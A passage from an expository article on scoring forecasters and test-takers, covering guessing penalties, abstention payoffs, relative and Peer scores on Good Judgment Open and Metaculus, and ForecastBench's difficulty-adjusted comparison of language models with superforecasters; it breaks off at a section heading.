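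If every student plays the best strategy, the classic penalty has almost no effect on the ranking. Andrà and Magnano consider a test of n questions with k options each. A student answers s questions with some confidence, gets c of them right, and has no idea about the others. Without a penalty, she guesses on those and expects r = c + (n − s)/k right answers. With a penalty, she can leave them blank and score f = c − (s − c)/(k − 1). The two are related by

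f = (kr − n)/(k − 1),

so a student who does better under one rule also does better under the other. Frary's student would expect 27.6 right answers if she guessed on her 13 blanks, and (5 × 27.6 − 50)/4 is again 22.

The penalty could still make scores less noisy. Thirteen blind guesses add an average of 2.6 right answers, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and none of that variation reflects knowledge. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) rejected the assumption behind the original formula but found penalties clearly superior under a different one, which he called for studies to test. In a 1975 paper that Andrà and Magnano quote, he supposed that students warned of a penalty leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise guess at random. The scoring rule gives them no reason to do this, since a blank and a blind guess have the same expected score. Frary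 reports that studies of the penalty found small and inconsistent effects, whether helpful or harmful.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, partly because scores then depend less on students' goals and on how well they judge their own uncertainty. Some students leave questions blank when they could have gained by guessing, and the penalty rule ranks them too low. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Yigal Attali later went further in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), calling the classic penalty an irrational practice that persists although a better one is available.

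Their argument is convincing for an exam, where a wrong answer harms nobody and the examiner wants to rank students. It's weaker where someone will act on the answers. Counting right answers sets the threshold at zero, so people answer everything and a user can't tell which answers are guesses. Neither rule seems to be the best available even for exams. Paris School of Economics' *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* summarises simulations in which tests scored by either rule needed about 30% more questions to be as accurate as tests with a better-chosen mark for blank answers.

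All these thresholds are for a student who cares only about her expected score. Some tests give 1/C of a point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer, which leads to the same threshold as the classic penalty. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two rules are equivalent only for students who are indifferent to risk. With five options, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1.25 points under the penalty and 1 point under the reward, so answering is a larger gamble under the penalty, which matters to a student who dislikes risk.

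### Abstaining from a probability forecast

An exam answer shows which option a student prefers but not how sure she is. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams on which students instead assign a probability to every option, and a scoring rule grades those probabilities. Such exams can also include a payoff for abstaining.

Write the Brier score as a reward, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is the outcome. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) uses this version, which runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster who believes p and reports it expects 1 − p(1 − p). If abstaining pays 0.84, she should answer when

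p(1 − p) < 0.16,

which means when p is below 20% or above 80%. Once she decides to answer, the 0.84 is no longer available whatever she reports, so the honest report is still her best one. Nor can she gain by answering dishonestly when her belief is inside the range, because a false report would earn even less in expectation than an honest one.

For any payoff a between 0.75 and 1, she abstains when her probability is between ½ − √(a − ¾) and ½ + √(a − ¾). A payoff of 0.79 gives a range of 30% to 70%, and 0.91 gives 10% to 90%. At 0.75 the range shrinks to a single point, because abstaining then gives the same score as saying 50%.

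A reader who knows the payoff, and trusts that the forecaster wants a high expected score, can therefore infer from an abstention that her belief lies between 20% and 80%. In effect, the site has added one more permitted report, "somewhere in this range", with a payoff that doesn't depend on the outcome. On the graph of expected reward against belief, this report is a horizontal line at 0.84 that replaces the bottom of the Brier curve. The resulting curve is still convex, so the combined rule is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper because forecasters with different beliefs inside the range all do best by abstaining.

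Abstaining lets forecasters get around a proper scoring rule only when the site leaves abstentions out of the final figure or gives them the wrong score. Leaving them out has the same effect as crediting the forecaster with her own current average for each one, since a skipped question then leaves that average unchanged. Someone with an average Brier loss of 0.16 has an average reward of 0.84, so she should skip the same questions as she would for a fixed payoff of 0.84. But the range of questions she should skip widens as her record improves, whereas a fixed payoff gives everyone the same range.

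The earlier ten-question example shows what the size of the payoff does. Forecaster A knows every true chance and now abstains whenever that pays better. B says 90% on the two questions with a true chance of 98% and abstains on the other eight. C abstains on everything, and D says 50% to everything. These are their expected totals when abstentions count:

| Payoff for abstaining | A | B | C | D |
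|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.23 | 7.95 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.84 | 8.68 | 8.67 | 8.40 | 7.50 |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | 9.87 | 9.90 | 7.50 |

A beats B in every row, whereas B was far ahead when the site averaged only over answered questions. At 0.84, though, A's lead is tiny because she gets no credit for knowing that three of the events have an 80% chance. At 0.99 she does best by abstaining on everything, which gives her the same score as C.

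### What the payoff costs the people who want forecasts

When a forecaster abstains, the site learns only that his belief p is inside the range. Treating every abstention as a forecast of 50% adds (p − ½)² to the expected Brier loss, which is up to 0.09 at the edges of a 20% to 80% range and 0.03 on average if beliefs are evenly spread across it. The missing information can matter more for a decision. A town that would prepare for a flood if the risk were above 30% can't tell from an abstention whether the forecaster believes the risk is 25% or 75%.

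A reported probability avoids this because it determines whether to answer or abstain at every threshold. Moon cites a 1989 result by Schervish that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, and the Brier score is a simple case. At threshold t, let a right answer earn 1 − t, a wrong answer lose t, and an abstention earn nothing. A person who reports confidence r in her answer would answer at every threshold below r and abstain at the rest. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, she earns r − r²/2 if she is right and −r²/2 if she is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − r)² and −r². The first is the Brier reward for a right answer, and the second is the Brier reward for a wrong answer, 1 − r², minus 1.

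With a single threshold, the designer also has to know how much harm a wrong answer does. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that people usually don't know this. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but the rule has λ = 1, someone who is 60% sure will answer and expect to gain 0.2 points, while the user expects to lose 3. The same wrong answer may also harm two users by different amounts, in which case no single threshold suits both. If the answerer reports a probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold.

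The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities people compare with it. Suppose a student thinks she has an 80% chance of being right, but her actual chance is 60%. With λ = 3, she answers because she expects to gain 0.2 points, but on average she loses 0.6. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They used several thresholds instead, one for each class of case. The student's mistake would also hurt her under the Brier score, but there someone could detect it from the probabilities she reported. If she abstains when she should have answered, she reports no probability to check.

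### Paying forecasters to find out more

A forecaster who can do research before answering will compare its cost with the rise in her expected score. Under the Brier score, that rise is the average squared distance that research moves her belief. If she starts at 50% and is equally likely to end up at 30% or 70%, she gains 0.2² = 0.04. If the payoff for abstaining is 0.84, she gains nothing, because she would abstain with or without the research.

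In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) asked which proper rule gives the strongest incentive to do research when scores must stay between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, no rule would be best, because the designer could always strengthen the incentive by scaling up every score. They found that the best rule is V-shaped. Plotted against the forecaster's belief, her expected score falls in a straight line to its lowest point at her starting belief, then rises in another straight line. If she starts at 50%, this amounts to giving her 1 point for predicting the outcome correctly and 0 for getting it wrong.

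The table gives the gain from research for a forecaster who starts at 50% and is equally likely to end up at either of two beliefs.

| Beliefs after research | V-shaped rule | Brier reward | Brier reward, 0.84 for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Each Brier gain is the square of the corresponding V-shaped gain. This is the worst case that Li and colleagues prove, in which the Brier score offers a gain of only c² where the best rule offers c. The shortfall is proportionally largest when research yields only a little information, which is often all anyone can get on a hard question. The payoff for abstaining makes the shortfall worse because it flattens the curve where the V-shaped rule has the tip of its V.

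But the payoff gives a forecaster more reason to investigate if she starts near 20% or 80%, where it creates new corners in the curve. Suppose she starts at 80% and expects research to move her to either 60% or 100%. Her expected gain from the research is 0.04 under the plain Brier reward. With a payoff of 0.84 for abstaining, the gain is 0.08, because she can abstain if the research leaves her at 60%. So the payoff shifts effort from questions she knows almost nothing about to questions she can nearly answer.

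V-shaped rules have two drawbacks. In its pure form, the rule reveals only whether the forecaster's belief went up or down, although Li and colleagues show that a slight adjustment makes it strictly proper while barely weakening the incentive. The designer also has to know the forecaster's starting belief. A rule with its point at 50% gives no reward for research that moves a belief from 90% to either 80% or 100%, whereas the Brier score gives 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that if the designer doesn't know the starting belief, no rule can improve on the Brier score's worst case by more than a factor of 32.

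Other work confirms that the best rule depends on what the forecaster can learn and how. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, find that the quadratic (Brier) and log scores are each optimal for some kinds of uncertainty about the forecaster's sources. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that rules that all reward honesty still differ in how precise a forecast they induce when gathering information is costly. When a forecaster learns over several periods, *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that moving the point of the V away from her starting belief can strengthen her incentive to keep working later, and that in some settings the best rule isn't V-shaped at all. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers forecasters who dislike risk, for whom the usual proper rules may not make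 honesty the best policy.

Li and colleagues also found that letting the forecaster choose a question can strengthen her incentive to work. In their example, a student grades several aspects of a classmate's work, and the teacher checks her grading. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no points, the student starts at 50% on each, and reading the work carefully has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the teacher averages ten separate scores, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, careful reading raises the student's expected score by only 0.05. If the student instead picks one point after reading, and the teacher scores only that one, she has a 65% chance of having settled at least one, and careful reading raises her expected score by 0.33. This works because the teacher wants to know whether the student read the work, and the same reading covers all ten points. The method would be a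 poor way to compare two students' knowledge, since a student who had settled one point would expect the same score as a student who had settled all ten.

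## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A fixed payoff for abstaining does not adjust for a question's difficulty. Instead, public forecasting sites mostly compare each forecast with other people's forecasts of the same event. A hard question lowers everyone's score, so its difficulty should cancel out in the comparison.

### Scoring against the crowd

A relative score is a forecaster's score minus the score of other forecasters on the same question. Suppose an event has a true chance p, she reports r, and the crowd's forecast is c. Under the Brier score, her expected relative score is

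[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = (r − p)² − (c − p)².

Lower scores are better. The question's difficulty, p(1 − p), cancels out. The crowd's loss doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting honestly.

Good Judgment Open ranks its members by comparing their scores with the crowd's on the questions they answered. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, it takes a member's average daily Brier score on each question and subtracts the average of the crowd's median score on the same days. It multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the member had an active forecast, then adds up the results over a set of questions. A skipped question adds 0. Members can't withdraw from a question once they have answered it, because otherwise they could delete a forecast that was clearly going to score badly.

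In the earlier ten-question example, forecaster A knew the true probability for every question, and forecaster B answered only the two easiest, saying 90% on both. Suppose the crowd says 50%, 70% and 90% on the three kinds of question.

| True chance | Number of questions | Crowd's forecast | A's expected relative score on each | B's expected relative score on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | no answer |
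| 0.8 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.0100 | no answer |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.0064 | 0 |
| Average over answered questions | | | −0.0043 | 0 |

B had a much lower average Brier loss than A. On this measure, he gets 0 because his forecasts add nothing to the crowd's, and A ranks above him.

Metaculus compares forecasters on the log score instead. If N people answer a question and forecaster i gave probability pᵢ to the outcome that occurred, her Peer score is

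Peerᵢ = 100 × [ln pᵢ − (average of ln pⱼ over the other N − 1 forecasters)].

Higher Peer scores are better. If three forecasters assigned probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to the actual outcome, their Peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. Metaculus points out that the scores on a question always add up to zero, since every gap between two forecasters counts for one and against the other.

The Peer score replaced an older Relative score that compared each forecast with the median of the others. That median is hard to beat, so most members had negative scores. Metaculus says many found this demoralising and that it discouraged them from entering tournaments. A Peer score of zero means average performance among members. This changes who should answer when a skipped question earns 0. Someone who is better than the average member but worse than the median forecast now gains points by answering,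 but would have lost them under the Relative score.

### Averaging relative scores

Relative scoring removes the effect of a question's difficulty, but scores still depend on the crowd's error. The best relative Brier score a forecaster can expect is −(c − p)², where c is the crowd's forecast and p is the true probability, so no one can expect to beat the crowd on a question where it is already right.

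Sempere and Lawsen state in their Theorem 3 that a forecaster who wants a low average relative score should answer a new question only if she expects her relative score on it to be below her average so far. The condition is the same as for the plain Brier average, with relative scores in place of losses. They add that the resulting selection isn't necessarily a problem, since it may direct attention to questions where the crowd needs help.

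A's average over all ten questions is −0.0043. The five coin tosses score 0 each, so dropping them improves her average to −0.0086. The two questions at 98% are then worse than her average, and dropping them too improves it to −0.010 on the three middle questions. If another forecaster, E, knew only about those three, answered only those, and made the same forecasts as A, she would rank above A.

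Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question on which the crowd's forecast is 5%. A forecaster who is certain that the event won't happen, and is right, improves on the crowd by 0.05² = 0.0025, or twice that on Good Judgment Open's scale. They give 0.00125, apparently because they halved the figure where the site doubles it. They observe that good forecasters tend to have averages below −0.05, so answering this question would worsen such a forecaster's average even if they knew the outcome.

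The scoring rule also affects which questions are worth picking. If everyone in the crowd holds the forecasts in the table, A expects a Peer score of about +2.6 on each question at 80% and +5.1 on each at 98%. The log score gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, so A would keep the two easiest questions and drop the three middle ones under an average Peer score, the reverse of her choice under the relative Brier score.

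Relative scores are comparable between forecasters only if the crowds they faced were about equally hard to beat. Suppose novices answer one question and all say 50%, while experts answer another and all say 80%, and both events have a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who says 80% on both has an expected relative score of −0.09 on the first and 0 on the second, although her two forecasts were equally good.

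### Totals, and copying the crowd

If the site adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, a question is worth answering whenever the expected relative score is better than 0. A then answers everything except perhaps the coin tosses, which make no difference to her. Her total is −0.043 and E's is −0.030, so the ranking is right.

Under a total, a forecaster who believes p and reports it expects to score −(c − p)² by answering. This is zero or negative whatever the crowd's forecast c is, so she never expects to lose. She does lose on average when her belief is further from the true chance than the crowd's forecast is. Most people on Metaculus were in that position against the old median, so it made sense for them to copy it.

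Copying can even earn points. Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 4 states that under a total, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should report the average community forecast and not leave it blank. It applies when the site subtracts the mean of the other forecasters' Brier scores. The proof uses the fact that the squared gap (r − y)² is a convex function of the report r, so a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. The loss on an average of several forecasts is therefore never greater than the average of their losses:

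(r̄ − y)² ≤ (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − y)²,

where r̄ is the mean of the n forecasts. The left side is the copier's loss and the right side is what the site subtracts from it, so her relative score is never worse than 0. For the Brier score the gap has an exact size, because

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − y)² = (r̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)².

The last term is the variance of the crowd's forecasts and doesn't depend on the outcome. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, a copier who says 70% gets −0.027 whether or not the event happens. Her score improves as the crowd disagrees more, even if she knows nothing about the question.

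The same argument holds for Peer scores because the log loss is also convex, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. Copying the same three people scores +2.8 if the event happens and +19.6 if it doesn't.

The theorem doesn't apply to Good Judgment Open, which subtracts the median score. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast closer to the outcome always has a lower loss, so with an odd number of forecasters, the median forecast has the median loss. Anyone who copies that forecast gets 0, the same as for skipping the question. A member can still gain when the crowd is slow to update. The site carries each forecast forward until its owner changes it, so the median on any day includes old forecasts. In the earlier election example, news raises the chance from 50% to 95% halfway through. If most members haven't noticed, someone who arrives then and reports 95% expects a relative score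 of about −0.10 on the whole question. She deserves credit for correcting the crowd, but following the news is a different skill from judging an uncertain event.

Widespread copying also makes the forecasts less useful to the people who rely on them. Sempere and Lawsen argue that it slows the community forecast's response to new information, because people who copy the average to collect a few points rarely come back to update. Their old copies then dilute the effect of any new, better-informed forecast on the average.

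Members who are scored against the crowd have a reason to want the crowd to be wrong. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates puppet accounts and has them answer badly. If ten real members have an average loss of 0.10 and she adds ten puppets, half saying 0% and half 100%, the average rises to 0.30 whatever the outcome. Her relative score improves by 0.20, but so does the score of every other real member who answered, so the trick works best on questions few others have answered.

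A milder version is to keep useful information to oneself. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time for this reason, especially in tournaments with prizes. Nine of the top ten had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. That seems low, but it is hard to say how much the scoring contributes without a comparison site that doesn't score people against each other.

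Finally, adding up scores rewards forecasters for answering more questions. A forecaster who improves on the crowd by 0.001 on each of a hundred questions ends with a total of −0.1 and beats forecaster A. Lewis makes this complaint about Good Judgment Open's challenge leaderboards, which he says have an "activity loading".

### Metaculus's leaderboard trials

When Metaculus replaced its points system in late 2023, it set up two accuracy leaderboards. According to its announcement, one is for people who forecast on many questions and the other is for people who research a few in depth.

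The first leaderboard adds up Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty about the right outcome would earn 100. An honest forecaster who knows the true probability expects to score 0 on a coin toss, 28 on an event with an 80% probability and 86 on one with a 98% probability. She never expects to lose points by answering, but she expects to gain far more from easy questions.

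The second leaderboard uses Peer scores, and the site tried several ways of combining them. With a plain average, the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. The designers then required at least 30 questions, and all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. When they raised or lowered the minimum, the top ranks went to people who had exceeded it by 1 to 20 questions. They disliked that the result depended so much on an arbitrary number and that someone with 29 questions would be left out entirely.

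The site's operators settled on adding imaginary questions. If a member has answered fewer than 40 questions, the site adds enough with a score of 0 to reach 40, then takes the average. Someone who averages +60 over five questions gets 300/40 = 7.5, while someone who averages +20 over 40 questions keeps a score of 20. The operators judged that this removed both the hard threshold and the lucky winners.

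The remedy amounts to dividing a member's total by 40 or by the number of questions she has answered, whichever is larger, so her incentives change once she has answered 40. Suppose her answers have averaged +20 and she expects +10 on one more question. Answering it raises her leaderboard score from 10 to 10.25 if she has answered 20 questions, but lowers it from 20 to 19.76 if she has answered 40. Until she reaches 40, she should answer whenever she expects to beat her peers. After that, Theorem 3 applies.

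Metaculus acknowledged that strategic users might avoid some questions for this reason and suggested two remedies. One was to let members declare, before their first forecast on a question, that the question won't count towards their average. The community would still get the forecast, but members would be openly choosing which questions to be scored on. The other was to weight each Peer score by the share of the question's lifetime for which a forecast was standing. Suppose a member averages +20 over 40 questions that she forecast from the start, then joins another halfway through and earns +20 for the rest. Counting zeros for the first half gives her +10 on that question, which would lower an unweighted average to 19.76. If it counts as half a question, her average stays at 20. Weighting removes the penalty for joining late, but answering a question on which she expects to do worse than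 usual would still lower her average.

### Tournament prizes before and after March 2024

Metaculus tournaments pay money, and Metaculus has used two formulas to divide it. Under the older one, a member's score was the sum of her Relative scores, and her share of the prize pool was proportional to

exp(score) × coverage.

The multiplier penalized skipping questions. If she had answered five questions out of ten from the start, answering a sixth raised her coverage from 50% to 60% and multiplied her share by 1.2, even if she only copied the median. She could score as low as −0.18 on that question and still break even. The formula therefore discouraged selection by rewarding people for forecasting on questions they had no view about.

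The exponential caused a different problem. Suppose the score is a sum of natural logarithms of r/m, where r is a forecaster's probability for the outcome that occurred and m is the median's. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the expected multiplier on a question is linear in her report, as is the expected score under the improper rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome. If she believes 60% and the median is 50%, the honest report multiplies her expected share by 1.04, but a report of 99% multiplies it by about 1.2. A forecaster with a small share of the pool who wanted to maximize her expected prize money should therefore have exaggerated, at the risk of losing nearly everything on a single wrong answer.

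In March 2024, Metaculus adopted a new formula for dividing a tournament's prize pool, and that formula was still in its rules in late August 2026. The site adds up a member's Peer scores over all questions, counting 0 for any she skipped and giving less weight to questions that are closely related to others in the tournament. Her share of the pool is proportional to the square of that total, but she gets nothing if the total is negative. The older formula applies only to tournaments that had ended by March 2024 and to some that were under way then.

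Squaring totals encourages forecasters to answer every question. If two forecasters each average +10 per question, one over 20 questions and the other over 40, their totals are 200 and 400, so the second gets four times the money. But squaring also rewards gambling a little, because the square of an uncertain total is on average larger than the square of its mean. Forecasters with totals near zero have the most reason to gamble. If a forecaster has 400 points and takes a gamble that is equally likely to add or subtract 30, her expected square rises by 0.6%. If she has 0 points, the same gamble gives her an even chance of a small prize instead of none. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and these numbers are consistent with that.

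The new formula doesn't prevent copying, since the community forecast usually has a positive Peer score. Many tournament questions therefore open with a hidden period, during which members can't see the community forecast. Metaculus can also make that period count for half or all of a question's coverage, however short it is. For some purposes it computes a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast a member has in place when the site reveals the community forecast. This removes the advantages of waiting and of updating often. Members can still copy a betting market that has opened a similar question.

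### Filling in a score for skipped questions

Imputation means giving a forecaster a score for a question she did not answer. The best-known case is the Good Judgment Project, the research project that led to Good Judgment Open. By one participant's account, it gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the people in the same group who had answered it. Another participant concluded that forecasters should pick questions on which they expect to beat the median, even if those questions look difficult.

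This is the same repair as a total of relative scores. Suppose there are Q questions. A forecaster's loss on a question is L and her group's median loss is M. Filling in M wherever she skipped, her average over all Q questions is

(1/Q) × [sum of M over all questions + sum of (L − M) over the questions she answered].

A forecaster's rank is the same whether a skipped question gets a relative score of 0 or the group's median score. If it gets the median, her total is the sum of the medians on all the questions plus her total relative score against the median. The sum of the medians is the same for everyone in the group, so the ranking depends only on the total relative score.

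Sempere and Lawsen propose a similar method, which assumes that a member forecast the community median until she entered her own forecast, and then averages her Brier scores over all questions. They say members would no longer need to copy the crowd by hand and would get no special reward for being first. They also think the method punishes people for leaving a bad community forecast uncorrected, which a relative score does not. A member who left it alone would get a worse score, but so would everyone else who did the same, so the ranking would be almost the same as with a total of relative scores. The method's main improvement is over an average of relative scores, because averaging over every question removes the incentive to pick questions selectively.

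The site can fill the gap with a forecast or a score, and the two affect incentives differently. If it fills in a forecast, whether the crowd's or a flat 50%, skipping is equivalent to submitting that forecast, so strict properness guarantees that the member's honest report scores at least as well in expectation. This guarantee doesn't hold if the site fills in a fixed score, as with the payoffs for abstaining in the previous section.

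### Standardised scores

A total of relative scores gives most weight to the questions on which forecasters differ most, which is how one question could spoil Lewis's result on a whole set. Researchers often correct for this by standardising scores within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the usual formula:

standardised score = (forecaster's mean daily Brier score − mean over forecasters) / standard deviation over forecasters,

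where the mean and standard deviation are those for the same question. A forecaster's overall score is then the average of her standardised scores over the questions she answered.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) used this method to rank members of Good Judgment Open, because members choose their own questions. The researchers wanted to know whether the way people explain their forecasts reveals their skill, and started with 441 yes-or-no questions and almost 427,000 forecasts.

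For ranking people after the event, the method is reasonable. If a site announced it as the rule, it would encourage dishonest reports, because the divisor depends on the outcome. Suppose the crowd's forecasts lie close together around c. The spread of their losses is then proportional to 1 − c if the event happens and to c if it doesn't. For an unlikely event, the site would divide by a large number if the event happened and by a small one if it did not, so being wrong about the surprise would cost relatively little. By the earlier formula for forecasts that count differently depending on the outcome, the best report for a forecaster who believes p is

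pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A forecaster who agrees with the crowd that an event has a 20% chance should report about 6%, and one who agrees on 5% should report 0.3%. The members that Zong and colleagues studied competed under the site's own rule, so this incentive didn't affect their forecasts.

Standardising also doesn't fix the earlier problems with averages. A forecaster who answers only the questions where she expects to beat her peers by the most will have a higher average than an equally good forecaster who answers everything, and someone who is average among experts still gets the same score as someone who is average among novices.

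### Estimating difficulty with a model

A two-way fixed effects model can correct for differences between opponents if enough people have answered overlapping sets of questions. In the model, a forecaster's loss on a question is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise. Fitting the model estimates all the numbers together.

Suppose F answered only question 1 and had a loss of 0.08, while G answered only question 2 and had a loss of 0.16. H answered both, with losses of 0.10 and 0.20, which suggests that question 2 is harder by 0.10. F beat H by 0.02 and G beat H by 0.04, so the model ranks G above F, although G's loss was twice as large. With one question each, these differences would be mostly noise, but the same reasoning works over hundreds of questions and long chains of forecasters who have questions in common.

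Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that these models can account for when a forecast was made, which comparing whole-question averages can't do fairly. They also describe a simpler measure that subtracts the consensus forecast's Brier score from the forecaster's at the same moment, so a late forecast is compared with a late consensus.

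The additive model's main assumption is that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone. This fails in the ten-question example, where one difficulty number per question can't fit both A and D, who says 50% to everything. Both expect to lose 0.25 on a coin toss, but on an event with a 98% chance, A expects to lose 0.23 less than D.

The model also works poorly when people answer only the questions they happen to know about. A Thai political scientist who forecasts only on Thailand will score very well, and the model will overestimate her general skill because it has no data on her forecasts about other subjects. The psychologist Edgar Merkle and colleagues have tried to model the choice of questions as well.

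### ForecastBench's rules for people and language models

ForecastBench is a public test on which the Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with human forecasters. It is the most elaborate attempt so far to rank forecasters who never answered the same questions. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions taken from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ordinary Brier scores stopped being comparable once models joined at different times and answered different questions.

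They switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For dataset questions, a two-way fixed effects model estimates the difficulty. For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score, so an entrant's adjusted score is her Brier score minus the market's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the code and data as of August 2026 and found that the market price used is the one on the day forecasts are due, and that a separate leaderboard for models without tools or market prices uses fixed effects for both kinds of question. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

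A model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear, and the benchmark fills in 50% for any missing forecast. Because a blank is scored as a 50% forecast, it can't beat an honest answer in expectation. The market's average Brier loss is about 0.077 and a 50% forecast always loses 0.25, so leaving a market question blank adds about 0.17 on average to the entrant's adjusted score for that question. A blank adds almost nothing only when the market itself is near 50%.

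Thirty-nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, none of which needed a filled-in forecast, while some AI entrants had more than 3,000. The superforecasters' median forecast had a plain Brier loss of 0.083 on those 57. Copying the due-date price on every market question in the benchmark's pool would have given a loss of 0.077 and a higher rank. On the superforecasters' own questions, however, the price had a loss of 0.100. Subtracting the price's loss on the same questions gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017 and the copier a score of 0.

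The benchmark converts these figures to a scale on which higher is better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines this Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Before publishing an adjusted market score, the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, so the published number depends on questions the forecaster never saw. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months because the question pool had become harder, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

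In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew its claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single question, the index is 100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the improper rule from the die example. Over hundreds of questions, the distortion is small because the average barely varies, so its square root is close to linear.

Copying market prices remains the benchmark's main weakness. Models on the main leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus estimates that submitting the displayed price every time would score 70.9 on the index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard score no better. He also compared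 the 527 entrants that had enough resolved market questions with the due-date price, and 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI would each have been significantly better if tested alone.

Subtracting the market's loss makes scores comparable only if a forecaster's lead or lag against the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Dominus found that it isn't: when the market's loss on a question was higher by 1 unit, the average entrant's was higher by only about 0.67, so entrants did best relative to the market where it was least certain. An entrant could therefore improve their adjusted score by choosing uncertain questions, whereas an average Brier loss rewards choosing near-certain ones. The difference between the most and least favourable groups of questions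 was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. The superforecasters' mix of questions happened to be almost neutral, and correcting for it changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

Even so, Dominus reports a simulation by the institute in which the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The simulation could test only the kinds of difference between questions that its designers included.

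In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warned that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already objected that humans and machines answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If both sides answered the same questions, that comparison would not need the adjustment.

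The table sets out the repairs, with the assumption each one needs for its ranking to reflect skill.

| Repair | What a skipped question earns | What it still rewards | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative or Peer score | Nothing; the average leaves it out | Picking questions where the crowd is most wrong | Everyone faces crowds with similar errors |
| Total relative score against the median | 0 | Answering more questions; correcting an out-of-date crowd | Everyone has similar time to spend and faces crowds that are equally hard to beat |
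| Average Peer score with zeros up to 40 questions | 0 up to the fortieth question, then nothing | Picking questions after the fortieth | Forty questions are enough to average out luck |
| Squared total of Peer scores | 0 | Answering more questions; copying the crowd once it is visible | The tournament has many independent questions |
| Filling in the group's median score | The median score | The same as a total relative score | The same as for a total relative score |
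| Standardised scores, averaged | Nothing; the average leaves it out | Picking questions; exaggerating, if forecasters know the rule | Forecasters are aiming at some other, proper score |
| Subtracting the market's loss, as on ForecastBench | The adjusted score of a 50% forecast | Copying the market price | A forecaster's lead over the market is the same on hard and easy questions |
| Two-way fixed effects | Nothing, unless the site fills in a forecast | Answering only where one has special knowledge | A hard question is equally harder for everyone, and enough forecasters share questions |

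## What people do when they can choose their questions

Every method for comparing forecasters who answered different questions assumes something about why answers are missing. Skipped questions do little harm to a ranking if forecasters were just busy, but forecasters who skip the questions they would have done badly on get scores that overstate their skill. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 among five university teams. Its volunteers had to answer at least 30 questions a year about world politics, but they could choose which ones.

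### How many questions forecasters answered

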